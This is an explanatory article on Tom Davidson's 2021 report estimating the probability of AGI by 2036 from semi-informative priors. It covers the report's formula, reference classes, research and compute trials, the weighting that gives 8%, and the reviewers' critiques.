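# Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors over AI timelines (2021) and how the estimate aged

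## What did the report ask, and how does its formula work?

Tom Davidson wrote *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. He estimated the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist by a given year, and his central estimate was about 8% by the end of 2036. He based it on the effort that had gone into AI research, the fact that this effort had not yet produced AGI, and comparisons with other ambitious technologies, without using any information about what AI systems can do.

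Open Philanthropy funds research and policy work on the risks of advanced AI, so it had a practical interest in how soon such AI might arrive. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who ran the organisation, put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016). He was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put it at 1% or more. By transformative AI he meant AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Luke Muehlhauser had made a short study of AI timelines for the organisation, but Karnofsky thought that expert surveys and extrapolated trends were not very informative. He relied more on long technical discussions that nobody had written up, so outsiders could not easily inspect the evidence behind the 10%.

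In longer investigations that followed, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would match the human brain's, and Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system. Davidson (2021) presented his work and Cotra's as different approaches to the same problem in *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, the summary he posted a day after the report came out.

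Davidson explains in a footnote that he chose 2036 so that readers could compare his result with Karnofsky's, which covered the 20 years from 2016. But Karnofsky was forecasting transformative AI, a broader category than Davidson's AGI. A system that only sped up scientific research could count as transformative without matching people at most other tasks. The same forecaster should therefore give AGI a lower probability than transformative AI by the same date.

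The report defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. Either a single artificial agent or a collection of narrower systems working together could qualify. A system that could do everything a chemist does, but at ten times a chemist's salary, would not.

### What the forecaster may know

Davidson asks the reader to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which most people take as the start of AI research. The only news this person gets is a yearly update on whether AGI exists and how much has gone into the field, measured for instance in researcher-years or in compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to develop AI systems). Davidson then asks what probability the person should give, in 2021, to AGI by some later year. This probability is a reasonable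 degree of belief, not an objective chance.

This is an outside view, a forecast based on comparable past cases that doesn't examine how the project at hand is going. The forecaster can still use the fact that a serious scientific field set out in 1956 to build AGI, and that science and engineering have produced many large advances over the last few centuries. The forecaster also knows that most relevant experts regard AGI as feasible in principle, and that it is an ambitious goal which would have a massive impact on society. Davidson also allows past and projected growth in research inputs, and some intuitions about what a sensible forecast looks like, such as that the chance of success next year should be lower after 500 years of failure than after 50.

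Davidson excludes all evidence about the methods and achievements of AI research. This rules out comparisons between human and machine abilities, estimates of how far the field has come or how much compute AGI will need, analogies between AI systems and brains, arguments from physical limits or theorems, and AI researchers' own timelines. Under this rule, he can't even argue that the best systems of 2021 were too far from AGI for it to arrive before 2023. He considers this a weakness because it makes the near-term probabilities too high.

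The two kinds of evidence are not completely separate. Someone in isolation who heard that the number of AI researchers was growing by about 10% a year might well guess that the field was making progress. Davidson concedes that the growth is evidence of progress and that his model does not take this into account.

He calls the resulting distribution a semi-informative prior because it draws on common sense and reference classes (sets of comparable past cases) but not on evidence about AI's capabilities. He meant it as a starting point. A reader who arrives at 5% can then ask whether the excluded evidence raises or lowers that figure.

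### Laplace's rule and its faults

The arithmetic begins with an old puzzle of Pierre-Simon Laplace's. Suppose all you know about the universe is that the sun has risen on each of the k days so far. What is the chance that it rises tomorrow? The sun has risen on 100% of observed days, but certainty is plainly too much after, say, three of them. Laplace supposed instead that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance p of rising each day, and that at the outset every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A run of k sunrises has probability p^k, so each value of p gains or loses credibility in proportion to p^k. The average of p under those weights is the integral of p^(k+1) from 0 to 1, divided by the integral of p^k over the same range. The first is 1/(k + 2) and the second 1/(k + 1), so the chance of another sunrise is

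(k + 1)/(k + 2).

After three sunrises, that gives 4/5. This equals the fraction of sunrises among the three real observations and two imaginary ones made before the first day, one a sunrise and the other a failure to rise. The imaginary ones are called virtual observations.

For AGI the run is a run of failures. Davidson first counts each calendar year as a trial. From Dartmouth to the end of 2020 there were 64 years without AGI, so the chance of a 65th failure is 65/66, and the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/66, or 1.5%. If that year fails too, the chance of yet another failure rises to 66/67, and so on. He multiplies 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 81/82, gets 0.8, and concludes that Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. (The product has one factor too many for sixteen years and should stop at 80/81. It hardly matters: the exact answer is then 16/81, or 19.8%.)

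Davidson rejects this number because the same rule would have given implausibly high odds in 1956. With no observations, the formula gives a 1/2 chance of AGI in the first year of work and a 10/11 chance, or 91%, within ten years. Very ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and a person in 1956 could have known that. An estimate that starts much too high will still be too high after being updated on 64 years without AGI.

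The other fault is that the ten-year figure depends on how long a trial lasts, even when nothing about AI changes. The 91% becomes 83% if a trial lasts two years, and 99% if it lasts a month.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, challenged both points in the comments under Davidson's summary. He argued that a high starting probability was perhaps not so absurd, since the Dartmouth organisers were optimistic enough to propose that ten people could make a significant advance in a two-month summer study. He also argued that the choice of unit eventually stops mattering. He applied the rule, assuming that AGI does not arrive before 2028, and got about 10% by 2036 whether a trial was a year or a day.

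Sempere's arithmetic about the unit is right, and switching to monthly trials barely changes the 20%. Davidson agreed, but replied that the unit only stops mattering once so much time has passed that, by Laplace's rule, AGI should almost certainly have arrived already. The rule gave only a 1 in 65 chance of reaching the end of 2020 without AGI. He thought the underlying problem was that the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success whether a trial lasts a day or 30 years. He accepted that the optimism at Dartmouth was some reason for a higher starting figure, but not for one as high as 50%. Even in his list of some of the best examples of quick and dramatic technical progress, the average milestone had taken more than 50 years, and the list left out the many projects that failed.

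Sempere also worried that lowering the starting probability because AGI is "highly ambitious", and then lowering it again for 64 years of failure, might count the failure twice, since people think AGI is hard partly because nobody has managed it. Davidson replied that AGI would have counted as highly ambitious in 1956 too, because it would automate nearly all labour. But he accepted that hindsight might have influenced his preferred values, and that if so they were too conservative.

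### Four inputs and one formula

Davidson's remedy keeps Laplace's machinery and makes its settings adjustable. There are four of them:

- The regime start-time is the date from which one counts failures, usually 1956.
- A trial is a unit of effort that might have produced AGI: a calendar year, a 1% rise in total researcher-years, or a 1% rise in the largest amount of compute that anyone has used to develop an AI system.
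- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the very first trial, before any failure.
- The number of virtual successes sets how slowly the estimate falls as failures accumulate.

Choosing all four inputs gives an update rule. With a forecast of how many trials will occur each year, the rule gives the probability of AGI by any given year. Laplace's calculation is the update rule that starts in 1956, treats each calendar year as one trial, and uses a first-trial probability of 1/2 and one virtual success.

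The formula follows from the virtual observations. Write the first-trial probability as 1/N and the number of virtual successes as v. For successes to make up 1/N of the virtual observations, there must be vN of those observations in all. After n real failures the successes still number v, while the total has grown to vN + n. The expected chance of success on the next trial, E(p), is the first number divided by the second, and dividing top and bottom by v gives

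E(p) = 1/(N + n/v).

In the denominator, N reflects how hard the forecaster thought AGI would be before anyone had tried to build it, and n/v reflects the failures since. If a forecaster starts at 1/100 and then sees 100 failures, one virtual success, the value Davidson mostly uses, gives an updated estimate of 1/200. With ten virtual successes, the estimate drops only to 1/110, as it might for someone with many close precedents to rely on. With a tenth of one, it drops to 1/1100.

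With v = 1 there is also a short expression for the chance of success somewhere in the next m trials. The chance that the next trial fails is (N − 1 + n)/(N + n), the chance that the one after it fails as well is (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on for m trials. When one multiplies these fractions, each denominator cancels against the following numerator, and what remains is (N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + m). The chance of at least one success is whatever is left over:

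m/(N − 1 + n + m).

Davidson's central value for the first-trial probability, with calendar-year trials, is 1/300. So N = 300, n = 64 failed years and m = 16 years to come, and the formula gives 16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or 4.2%. The other definitions of a trial account for most of the rise from 4.2% to 8%. With n = 0 and m = 299, the formula gives exactly one half, so a person in 1956 who accepted a first-trial probability of 1/300 would have had to give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 299 years.

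The formula's input and output are easy to confuse. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a visual guide to the report, gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%. That figure is his calendar-year result for 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would mean N = 25 and a result of 16/104, about 15%.

With the new rule, the estimate also no longer depends on whether a trial is a month or a year, provided the first-trial probability is chosen to match the trial's length. One of Davidson's examples assumes a 10% chance of AGI in the first 20 years of effort. That requires N = 181 with yearly trials and N = 2,161 with monthly trials, and both give a 6.2% chance of AGI by 2036.

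The formula assumes that every trial has the same chance of success. Davidson acknowledges that this is unrealistic, since nobody was going to build AGI in 1957, because later steps have to build on earlier ones. He therefore tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower probabilities for the early years, but after a few decades they agreed with the simple formula to within a factor of two, because the isolated forecaster has no idea how many steps remain, and it might be only one. Davidson tested just a few such models and does not call the argument conclusive. It also applies only to a forecaster in isolation, and anyone who can see that several hard steps remain has good reason to give a lower probability.

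### Why sixty-four failures count for so little

In this framework, 64 years of failure greatly reduce the estimated chance of AGI arriving soon only if the initial estimate was high. Davidson illustrates this with a traveller in an unfamiliar country who has seen ten days without rain. If the traveller initially gave rain a 1/2 chance each day, the estimate falls to 1/12. If the initial estimate was 1/50, it falls only to 1/60, since ten dry days are roughly what the traveller expected.

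The same thing happens with AGI. The table applies the formula to a 16-year span, first after no failures and then after 64, counting each calendar year as one trial and assuming one virtual success.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 16 years, as seen in 1956 | Chance of AGI by 2036, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
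| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

At 1/300, the field's record of failure lowers the estimate by less than one percentage point. At the top of the table the record matters much more, capping the estimate at 20% however optimistic the forecaster was in 1956. It barely lowers a sceptic's estimate. For the formula to give 1% by 2036, N has to be about 1,500, so the forecaster must have believed at the outset that AGI would more likely than not take about 1,500 years of effort. Davidson concludes that a figure much below 5% has to come from an expectation of that kind or from the evidence about AI itself that his forecaster never sees.

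## How were the inputs chosen, and how did they give 8%?

Past failures barely lower the estimate unless the forecaster started with a high first-trial probability, so the answer depends mostly on that probability. Davidson estimated it from four reference classes. For each, he asked what first-trial probability would suit projects of that kind, then how closely AGI resembles them. He chose these four because they gave him usable numbers, and he doesn't claim they are the closest comparisons available.

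### The first-trial probability

Davidson most trusted the reference class of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious field of science or engineering is explicitly trying to build. In the supplement *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a technology counts as feasible if a large proportion of experts say it will eventually be possible and a reasonable proportion say it may be possible within a number of decades. He put AGI in this class and noted that forty organisations were actively researching it. The main report lists 11 successes of such fields, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because a list of successes is a biased sample, he also made a conservative estimate of a 25% chance of AGI in the first 100 years of effort, or a first-trial probability of 1/300. His optimistic estimate was 50% within 50 years, or 1/50. He thought anything below 1/3000 was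 hard to defend, because it would give a serious field only about a 3% chance of achieving a central aim in a century. On the Open Philanthropy blog, he favoured a higher floor of 5% within the first 50 years, or about 1/950.

The same reasoning should apply to every other transformative technology that a field is trying to build, but a forecaster who applied it to them all might predict a revolution every few years. To avoid this, Davidson supposed that fields were attempting ten such technologies in 2020 and expected fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive within ten years, which gave a cap of 1/100. (Half a success in a hundred technology-years is 1/200 a year, so the cap presumably allows for past failures, since a field that began at 1/100 and has failed for a century is down to 1/200.) If he expected fewer than 0.25 arrivals, the cap fell to 1/300. He thought the comparison highly relevant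 in principle but had very little confidence in the precise numbers.

The historical frequency of transformative developments sets another upper limit, because AGI can't be more likely to arrive next year than a transformative development of any kind. Davidson assumed that two developments of that size have occurred, and he spread the chance of another over the years in proportion to how much technological progress each year saw. That gave a first-trial probability below 1/130. This reference class quantifies a common objection, that AGI would change the world too much to be realistic. He called the class only somewhat informative because very few past developments, and possibly none, had an impact comparable to AGI's.

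Of Davidson's reference classes, mathematical conjectures have the best data, but he considered them the least informative because he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* lists conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and gives the dates they were proposed and resolved. About half were still open after 100 years, though AI Impacts warns that various biases probably distort the data, which cover only conjectures that people remember as notable. Davidson put the annual chance of resolving an open conjecture at about 1/170.

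These figures don't fit together especially well. The optimistic 1/50, for instance, exceeds both caps. Davidson didn't combine them with a formula but settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, leaning towards the upper end. He said that if he had to pick a number, it would be about 1/300, "perhaps higher". That is the conservative estimate from the class he trusted most, and it is right at the stricter of the two caps from other current technologies.

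He calls all of these arguments fairly weak, and says that others could reasonably differ from his numbers by at least a factor of three in either direction. With calendar-year trials, a factor of three either way gives probabilities from 1.6% to 8.9% by 2036, which covers nearly his whole preferred range. Reviewers suggested other reference classes, such as ancient ambitions like immortality and turning lead into gold, or the gap between Babbage's idea of a computer and Turing's. Davidson didn't know what first-trial probabilities those would give. He also hadn't counted how often scientific fields achieve their central aims, or tested his method on the technologies that people in 1920 expected, though he listed both as future work. The most important input is therefore a personal judgement, loosely constrained by rough calculations.

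### Counting research instead of years

If each calendar year is one trial, 1957 and 2019 have equal weight, although the field was tiny in 1957 and, by one count, 22,400 people published AI research in 2019. Davidson's researcher-year approach accounts for this growth by defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far.

He justified the percentage with a model of research from the economist Charles Jones. Let A be the level of AI technology, L the number of researchers and R all the researcher-years worked so far. The model is

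dA/dt = δLA^φ,

where δ is a constant and φ describes how past progress affects present research. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make new ones easier, and if it is negative they make them harder. During the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology advanced at a roughly constant percentage rate, which suggests that φ is below 1. Dividing both sides by A^φ and integrating then gives

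A^(1−φ) = (1−φ)δR.

So A is proportional to R raised to the power 1/(1−φ), and every 1% rise in R raises A by the same percentage. If φ is 0.5, for example, 1% more research always improves technology by about 2%. Davidson also assumes that every 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so the chance per 1% rise in R is constant too.

He concedes that this last assumption is not trivial, since one could instead give every researcher-year the same chance. But in a field that grows exponentially, that would put most of the probability into a period of about 20 years, and he didn't think the isolated forecaster could know the date that precisely.

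Each new trial is a 1% increase in total researcher-years, so it needs its own first-trial probability. Davidson asked what growth in research he had implicitly assumed when he chose 1/300 for a calendar year, and used 4.3%, the average yearly growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014. At that rate, total researcher-years rise by 1% about 4.23 times a year. A first-trial probability of 1/300 per calendar year gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 299 years, and those years contain about 1,265 of the new trials.

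AI research grew faster than that. Davidson's preferred source, the AI Index for 2019, put the growth in peer-reviewed AI papers at 11.4% a year over two decades, and he used 11%. That makes about 10.5 trials a year, so there were about 671 failures from 1956 to 2020 and there would be another 168 trials by 2036. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then

168/(1,265 + 671 + 168) = 8.0%.

Each year of AI research counts as about two and a half years of work in an ordinary field. This adds both past failures and future trials, but because the first-trial probability is so low, the extra failures lower the estimate less than the extra trials raise it.

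The doubling from 4% to 8% depends on the ratio between two growth rates, and Davidson had no good measurement of either. His sources for AI's growth ranged from 3% to 21% a year, which would put the probability by 2036 anywhere from 3.2% to 11%. He also suspected that the typical field grows faster than 4.3%, because a few large, slow fields can lower the overall rate. Replacing 4.3% with 8.6%, which is at the high end for individual fields, lowers the estimate to 5.1%.

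### Counting compute

Davidson based the third kind of trial on the idea that larger training runs drive progress in AI. Each trial is a 1% rise in the compute used for the largest run, counting from the amount one dollar bought in 1956. By his figures, the price of computation had since fallen by a factor of 10^11, and the largest training run by 2020, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million. Multiplying the two gives a rise in compute of roughly 59 doublings without AGI.

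To count future trials, Davidson had to guess how much the largest training run would cost in 2036. He considered $100 million a conservative figure because spending on the largest runs had grown more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. His aggressive figure was $100 billion, from the high end of a tentative forecast by Cotra, and he thought it plausible only if it was already clear that earlier systems could make money. He used $1 billion in his final central calculation. In every case he assumed that computation would also become 100 times cheaper.

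One way to set the first-trial probability is to convert it from the researcher-year figure, assuming that one doubling of total research is equivalent to X doublings of compute. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is about 5.5 halvings, in a period when total research roughly doubled, so Davidson used X = 5. The 299 years of typical research growth contain about 18 doublings of research, equivalent to about 91 doublings of compute. Spending $100 million in 2036 would add 11 doublings of compute to the 59 already past, giving a probability of 11/(91 + 59 + 11), or about 7%. Spending $100 billion would add 21 and give 12–13%. The choice of X matters a good deal, since X = 1 would give 13% and 22%.

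The other way is to compare AI training with biology. Carlsmith's median estimate was that 10^15 operations a second would match the brain. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so on that estimate a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations over thirty years of growing up and learning. Under Davidson's lifetime anchor, AGI has an even chance of arriving by the time a training run uses that many operations.

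The evolution anchor puts the 50% chance of AGI much further off, at 10^41 operations, which is Cotra's estimate of the computation performed by the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history. Davidson combined this anchor with a later starting point for counting failures. He assumed that AGI will need at least as much computing power as a brain and that developers will have to run it for about two weeks to remove the bugs. On those assumptions, no system developed with less than about 10^21 operations could have been AGI, so he didn't count failures below that level.

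Oddly, the anchor with the far more distant halfway point gives higher probabilities of AGI by 2036, at 13% to 22% depending on spending, compared with 9% to 16% for the lifetime anchor. This is because it starts late, at 10^21, and GPT-3 had covered only about 2.5 of the 20 factors of ten between there and the halfway point at 10^41. Spending $100 million would cover another 3.3, so the chance is 3.3/(20 + 2.5 + 3.3), or 13%. Under the lifetime anchor, AI developers had almost reached the halfway point by 2020 without producing AGI, which roughly halves the chance that the next trial succeeds.

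Davidson also tried spreading the probability evenly over those 20 factors of ten, with 20% held back for amounts beyond 10^41. That gave 15% to 29%. The average of all four methods, with equal weight on the conservative and aggressive spending figures, was about 15%.

The forecaster is supposed to know nothing about AI except how much has gone into it, but these inputs draw on much more. Davidson concedes that the ImageNet result is not strictly allowed and that the biological anchors depart somewhat from the spirit of the report. He kept the anchors because their results were broadly similar to those of his other method.

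### Combining the rules

The calendar-year, researcher-year and compute rules give 4%, 8% and 15% respectively. Davidson combined them using a hyperprior, which is a set of weights over several update rules. He then revised the weights according to how well each rule predicted the absence of AGI so far.

He explains the revision with a button that has either an 80% or a 1% chance of making a popping sound on each press. A coin flip decided which, and you don't know the result. Before the first press, your probability of a pop is 40.5%. If you press and hear nothing, your probability that the button has the 80% setting falls from 50% to 17%, and your probability of a pop on the next press falls to about 14%. In the same way, an update rule that made AGI likely by 2020 should lose weight to one that didn't.

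In the central calculation, each kind of trial starts with a weight of 30%, and the remaining 10% is for the possibility that AGI is impossible. The 30% for compute is split into 5% for the exchange-rate method, 10% for the lifetime anchor and 15% for the evolution anchor. In the detailed inputs, the evolution anchor starts at 10^21 operations, not at a date, although the report's summary table describes the start-times as 85% on 1956 and 15% on 2000. The other columns of the table below follow from Davidson's inputs and the formula, with $1 billion of spending in 2036.

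| Update rule | Starting weight | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | Revised weight | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 33% | 4% |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 65% | 26% | 8% |
| Compute, exchange rate | 5% | 61% | 4% | 9% |
| Compute, lifetime anchor | 10% | 51% | 7% | 11% |
| Compute, evolution anchor | 15% | 89% | 18% | 16% |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 13% | 0% |

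Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives about 7.4%. Davidson's figure is 7.5%, which he rounds to 8%. The evolution anchor contributes nearly three percentage points, more than any other rule, although it started with half the weight of the calendar-year rule. If its 15% weight went to the exchange-rate method instead, the total would be about 6%. So a good part of the 8% comes from an estimate of how much computation evolution performed, and a forecaster would learn little about that from yearly updates on researchers and compute.

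Davidson also made a low and a high estimate, by shifting several inputs in the same direction at once.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (calendar year) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a 1956 start | 100% | 85% | 20% |
| Weight on calendar years / researcher-years / compute | 50% / 30% / 0% | 30% / 30% / 30% | 10% / 40% / 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
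| Largest training spend in 2036 | not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| **AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

Davidson set the weights by intuition and describes the low and high cases as quite extreme. The figures for 2100 are even cruder. They assume that growth in research slows to about 4% a year after 2036 and that spending on the largest training run stops rising.

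### What moves the answer, and what past failure can show

The first-trial probability matters most. Raising it from 1/1000 to 1/100 increases the calendar-year result from 1.5% to 9%. The choice of trial matters second most, since it can nearly quadruple the central figure. Epoch AI likewise considers the reference classes and the upward adjustments from the other kinds of trial the most important parts of the framework.

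Starting the count later raises the estimate substantially only when the first-trial probability is high, because only then would the excluded failures have lowered it much. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, starting the calendar-year count in 2000 raises the result only from 4.2% to 4.8%. For researcher-years, a late start raises Davidson's high estimate from 15% to 25%. The number of virtual successes matters less in the final mixture, where using 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the central estimate by less than one percentage point.

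Davidson claims that past failure alone cannot justify a figure far below 5%. To test this, we can give failure as much influence as possible by starting from Laplace's 1/2 and counting failures from long before 1956. People have arguably been trying to automate their work since at least 5000 BC, though an ancient year saw far less technological progress than a modern one. Counting each of those years as a full trial would put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 0.2%. Davidson tried weighting the years by world population, by economic growth and by growth in French income per head, and found that everything before 1956 amounts to between 139 and 220 modern years. With these weightings, the chance of AGI by 2036 is between 5% and 7%, even when starting from 1/2.

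A forecaster can get a lower estimate by choosing fewer virtual successes, so that each failure counts for more. With 0.1 virtual successes and a first-trial probability of 1/100, the estimate is 2%. Davidson rejects this setting because 50 years of failure would then cut the yearly chance from 1/100 to 1/600, although someone who started at 1/100 should find 50 failures unsurprising. This argument is reasonable but relies on intuition. Using 0.5 virtual successes, which is within the range he accepts, gives between 1% and 5% when combined with the very early start. His "5%" is therefore rough, and it is safer to read his claim as a warning against estimates well under 1%.

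Failure can justify a much lower figure if AGI consists of several independent parts and more than one of them is still missing. Suppose three parts remain, and a forecaster applies Laplace's rule to each after 64 years without success. Each has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, so the chance that all three do is 0.8%. But the forecaster in isolation can't use this argument, because it depends on knowing what the AI systems of 2020 lacked.

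## What weight did reviewers, Karnofsky and Davidson himself give the estimate?

Open Philanthropy commissioned three outside reviews of a draft whose central estimate was about 7%. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser wrote one together, and the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern each wrote one. Davidson published all three with his replies.

### Objections to a single number

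Hájek and Strasser disliked the decimal place in the draft's 7.3%, complaining that such precision hid a vague question, vague inputs and a series of arbitrary choices. A critic later quoted this passage under the Future Fund's announcement of an essay prize on AI. Hájek and Strasser wanted a wider range. They also raised the more radical possibility that evidence this thin doesn't justify any exact probability, and that a forecaster should hold a set of probabilities without favouring one. Davidson's range of 1% to 18% covers the answers that people with different inputs would reach, so it differs from such a set because each person would still have an exact probability.

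Halpern had a similar complaint but cared more about what it meant for decisions. He called the report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI would arrive, and thought its answer was probably as reasonable as any other single estimate, but he didn't think one should want a single estimate. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about its bias will both give heads a probability of 1/2, even though the first knows much more about the coin. Davidson's hyperprior averages several update rules that give different probabilities, and the average doesn't show how much they differ. Halpern preferred to keep the rules separate, give each a weight, and choose the action with the smallest weighted regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best available action.

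Davidson's reply included a small example in which Halpern's rule and expected value maximisation recommend different choices. Investing in AI safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far off, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Of five equally weighted probability distributions, one treats AGI as near and four treat it as far off. Investing is therefore worth 3/5 on average, so someone maximising expected value doesn't invest. But an investor can regret the choice by at most 1, while someone who doesn't invest can regret it by up to 2, so Halpern's rule recommends investing. Davidson thought the question deserved further work, but he had wanted to start with the simplest analysis. To compare decision rules, he would have had to model what funders could do and what each action would be worth.

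Halpern also suspected that ten clever people would think of factors the report had missed, such as a government turning against AI research or one country attacking another that seemed close to AGI. Davidson accepted this and described his results as one perspective on the question, not a comprehensive analysis.

Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) makes its most damaging point about the shape of the distribution. In the calendar-year model, as seen from 1956, the first year is the single most likely year for AGI, and each later year is slightly less likely. The true distribution might be more of a lump, with almost no chance for decades, then a rise and a fall. The two distributions can have the same median but give very different probabilities for the early years. Hanson was therefore more comfortable using such a simple model to estimate a median than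 a low percentile, and the estimate for AGI by 2036 concerns the low end of the distribution.

The pseudonymous critic nostalgebraist, who quoted these passages in September 2022, considered all three reviews strongly negative. Nostalgebraist argued that anyone who agreed with them would not use the report to guide decisions in the way Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead advocated. (Beckstead had prompted Davidson to write the report, and entrants for the Future Fund's prize had to change Beckstead's probabilities.) Davidson answered that Hájek, Strasser and Halpern had objected to the estimate's precision and its use of a single probability measure, and had not called it too high or too low. He didn't contest the description of Hanson's review. Davidson was right about the other reviewers' objections, but nostalgebraist's point was about decisions. Halpern's objection matters to a funder deciding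 how much money to move based on an 8% chance, even if 8% is a good average.

### Must every trial have the same chance?

Hanson's lump is one form of the main objection to the report, that AI research is not a series of independent trials with a constant chance of success. Davidson agrees that it isn't. The easiest fix is to start counting trials later, so someone who thinks AGI was out of reach for the field's first ten years can start in 1966. Davidson found this unsatisfying because the real chance would rise gradually rather than jump from zero in 1966.

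He preferred to divide AGI into parts. Suppose it consists of k independent parts, each following the formula with one virtual success and the same N. The chance that one part is complete within t years is t/(N − 1 + t), so the chance that all of them are complete is

[t/(N − 1 + t)]^k.

Davidson chose N so that the chance of AGI within the first 100 years matched the simple model's, which is 25% for a first-trial probability of 1/300. He then updated only on the fact that at least one part was still missing at the end of 2020. The table gives the resulting chances of AGI by 2036 with calendar-year trials, for three first-trial probabilities in the simple model.

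| Parts that AGI consists of | Starting from 1/50 | Starting from 1/300 | Starting from 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (the simple model) | 12% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| Two | 14% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| One hundred | 15% | 6.9% | 2.9% |

Adding parts is meant to make AGI harder in the model, but it raises the estimate because the chance of AGI over the first century is fixed. The early years get almost none of that chance, so more of it falls in later years, including 2020 to 2036. When Davidson required ten steps in a fixed order, the yearly chance stayed below the simple model's for about 50 years and then rose above it.

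So Hanson's lump, if it looks like this, changes the answer by less than a factor of two, but that depends on how little the forecaster knows. In the two-part model, N is about 101, and a part still missing after 64 years has a chance of 16/(100 + 64 + 16), or 8.9%, of arriving by 2036. The isolated forecaster knows only that AGI doesn't exist, and by the same formula should give a 56% chance that one part is missing and 44% that both are. Nearly all of the 5.4% comes from the case where only one is missing. If the forecaster could see from the AI systems of 2020 that both were missing, the estimate would fall to 8.9% of 8.9%, or 0.8%.

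Halpern's worry about successive breakthroughs applies here too. He wrote that if AGI needs three breakthroughs, the forecaster will have to recalculate the parameters after each one. The problem doesn't arise within Davidson's exercise, because his forecaster never learns of breakthroughs, but it does for anyone who does learn of them.

The choice of 100 years as the fixed point also matters. Davidson points out that starting from 1/1000, assuming 100 parts, and holding fixed the chance of AGI within 500 years leads to a very low estimate. With those numbers, the formula gives about 0.1% by 2036, compared with 1.5% in the simple model. He thinks it is unreasonable to be confident that AGI is that hard, given how often other ambitious fields have succeeded, but reasonable to give the idea some weight. The parts must also be independent, so that solving some of them easily is no evidence about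 how hard the rest are. He calls this fairly unrealistic, though it needs to hold only roughly, and only for two of the parts.

Davidson's remaining answer is that a forecaster could start directly from the curve that the formula produces, with its median of 299 years of effort, and never mention trials. The forecaster would still have to justify the 299 years, but this partly answers a commenter under Epoch AI's guide to the report, who thought it made no sense to speak of a "first trial" and called the framework useless.

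To test how much the shape of the curve matters, Davidson kept the first-year chance at 1/300 but didn't lower the yearly chance after each failure. This raised the result for 2036 from 4.2% to only 5.2%. With a first-year chance of 1/100, the same change raised it from 8.9% to 15%. He expects any other reasonable curve with comparable inputs to change the result by less than a factor of two, unless it treats 2020 to 2036 as a special period, though he admits his argument for this isn't conclusive. Evidence about AI systems could be a reason to treat those years as special, by making AGI either more or less likely in them. The constant-chance assumption is therefore a small problem for the isolated forecaster but a much larger one for a reader who wants to adopt the 8% as their own belief.

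Another worry is that the method would assign a non-negligible probability to almost anything, such as the coming of the Messiah or the discovery of the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that those cases call for different inputs. Neither is a central aim of a serious scientific field. People searched for the philosopher's stone for a very long time, and a forecaster should put more weight on the stone being impossible, whereas human beings show that general intelligence can exist.

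He is less sure that the method can distinguish between AI milestones. He would have used different reference classes to forecast a grandmaster-level chess program or a superintelligence, but he accepts that his judgements might not reflect small changes in the milestone.

### What Karnofsky took from the report

Karnofsky applied Davidson's figures to a slightly different target, transformative AI, in a 2021 series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. In *AI Timelines* (2021), he collected the evidence on when such AI might arrive and gave his own probabilities. He noted that the forecasts he had gathered were for systems at least as capable as transformative AI, so their probabilities should, if anything, be too low for it.

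| | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Davidson's report | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own view | over 10% | about 50% | about two-thirds |

Karnofsky listed the survey and Cotra's work as probability estimates. He put Davidson's report under another heading, "Angles on the burden of proof", with work on economic growth, past hype about AI, and whether any one century is likely to be the most important. The work under that heading bears on whether transformative AI this century is such an extraordinary claim that only overwhelming evidence could support it, as a sceptic might say. Karnofsky took from Davidson that nobody should be too surprised if transformative AI comes soon, because the history of AI is short and investment in it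 is rising fast.

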